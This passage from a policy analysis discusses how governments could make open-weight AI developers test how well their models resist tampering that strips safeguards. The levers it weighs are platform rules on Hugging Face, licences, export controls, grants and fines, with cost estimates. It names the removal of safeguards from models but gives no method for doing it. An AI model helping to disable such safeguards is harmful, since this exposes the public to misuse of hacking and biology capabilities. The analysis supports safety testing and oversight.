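Governments can influence foreign developers they cannot fine by regulating the platforms that host their models. Chinese companies publish on Hugging Face, an American site, because many users look for models there. A law could require the site to display the result of an independent tampering test beside each powerful model, or to remove copies advertised as having disabled safeguards.

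The platform could not sensibly require a test of every model. At $18,000 each, testing 200,000 text models would cost $3.6 billion. Testing the 100 most capable would cost $1.8 million, or somewhat more if they were large. An outside body would need to choose those models, because the platform earns nothing by discouraging downloads.

Removing altered models from one site would make them harder to find, even though users can turn to others, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Displaying a score for how well each base model resists tampering would also help honest developers who adapt these models, because they currently have no easy way to compare them on this.

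Licences are a weaker tool because a developer can ban a use at little cost but has almost no means of enforcing the ban. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Governments have more direct power over closed models than over open ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access to two Claude models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Nobody can switch off downloaded weights, so export controls on an open model have to act before publication, and American controls cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own.

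### Whether stricter rules would drive out open models

In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (quoted by ComplexDiscovery). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI soon joined, though both sell mostly closed models.

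Their argument has some force. Open weights let a hospital or a small firm run a capable model on its own machines, adapt it and keep its data private. Customers of a closed service can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's did. If American rules made open release too risky, many users would download Chinese models instead of moving to closed ones. Hedlin argues this would leave the world with more dangerous models and less American influence over them.

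Several signatories, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, would profit from light regulation because they sell chips or rent out computing power. But according to Tom's Hardware, the signatories also include developers that already publish model weights, such as Arcee AI and Reflection. These developers are much smaller than Meta, and the cost of a badly designed rule would hurt them.

The argument counts against bans, but much less against tests. Even Anthropic, which had not signed when Axios published its report, opposes a blanket ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies prefer rules aimed at specific risks and misuse. The releases by OpenAI and Thinking Machines show that testing is compatible with openness, at least for developers with their resources. A platform rule would also apply to both Chinese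 and American weights, which would reduce the incentive to switch.

The disagreement is sharper over hacking than over biology. For biology, a developer can filter out much of the hazardous knowledge and still sell a useful general model. Nobody has shown how to do this for computer security without harming defenders, so a strict limit on how well a model can hack after someone tampers with it might well keep the strongest open coding models off the market. A regulator could reasonably demand robust protection for biology now. For hacking, it could ask only for tests, advance warning and early access for defenders, as Z.ai provided with GLM-5.3.

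### Matching levers to three developers

The examples here are a small base developer with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, an adapter that hosts a customised chatbot, and a large company that publishes the weights of a leading model. The figures for the first two come from the earlier price estimates.

| Developer | Main obstacle | Suitable lever | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base developer | Labels and testing | A grant for data filtering, paid after a tampering test | $27,800 each, plus $200,000 for shared labels |
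| Adapter | No access to pre-training; no money for expert tests | A filtered base model and a shared, expertly tested guard model | $174,000 to test the guard model; hundreds of millions for a leading base model |
| Large open-weight developer | Little financial reason to act | A required test of the tampered model before release, with fines and platform duties | About $195,000 for the developer's filter, plus testing |

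For the small base developer, the grant covers $9,800 of filtering and $18,000 of testing. A programme for 100 such developers would cost about $3 million, including one set of labels. Paying the grant only after the test discourages a developer with little exposure to harm from taking the money and filtering badly. A fine would be a poor substitute because it would have to be small enough for the developer to pay, and the developer might stop publishing instead.

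The adapter can't use that grant. If it makes its own guard model, testing it would cost $174,000, more than the adapter's whole budget. If 50 adapters instead used one guard model and each spent $5,000 checking it against its own policy, they would spend $424,000 in total, including the shared test, compared with $8.7 million for separate tests. A government could pay for the shared test and require public bodies to buy only from adapters that use a tested guard model. This would protect the hosted chatbot, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing the underlying weights. For that, the adapter needs a better base model, which it can choose only if somebody has built one and published its test results. A minimum standard for the adapter alone would do nothing to make such a model available, and might even lead the adapter's supplier to do less.

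The large open-weight developer can already afford filtering, so a grant would mostly pay for work it could fund itself. If filtering costs $195,000 and the maximum fine is $1 million, the chance of a fine has to exceed about 20% before filtering saves the developer money. With Europe's €15 million maximum, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. This comparison makes fines look more effective than they are, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and a poor filter might fail the test anyway, as OpenAI's apparently would have.

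If the developer is in Shenzhen and has no European office, the authorities may be unable to collect the fine. They would then have to rely on the company's desire for things from abroad, such as paying customers for its hosted service and access to Hugging Face. A rule that made both depend on a published tampering test would give the company a reason to run one, even if its own government never asked for it.
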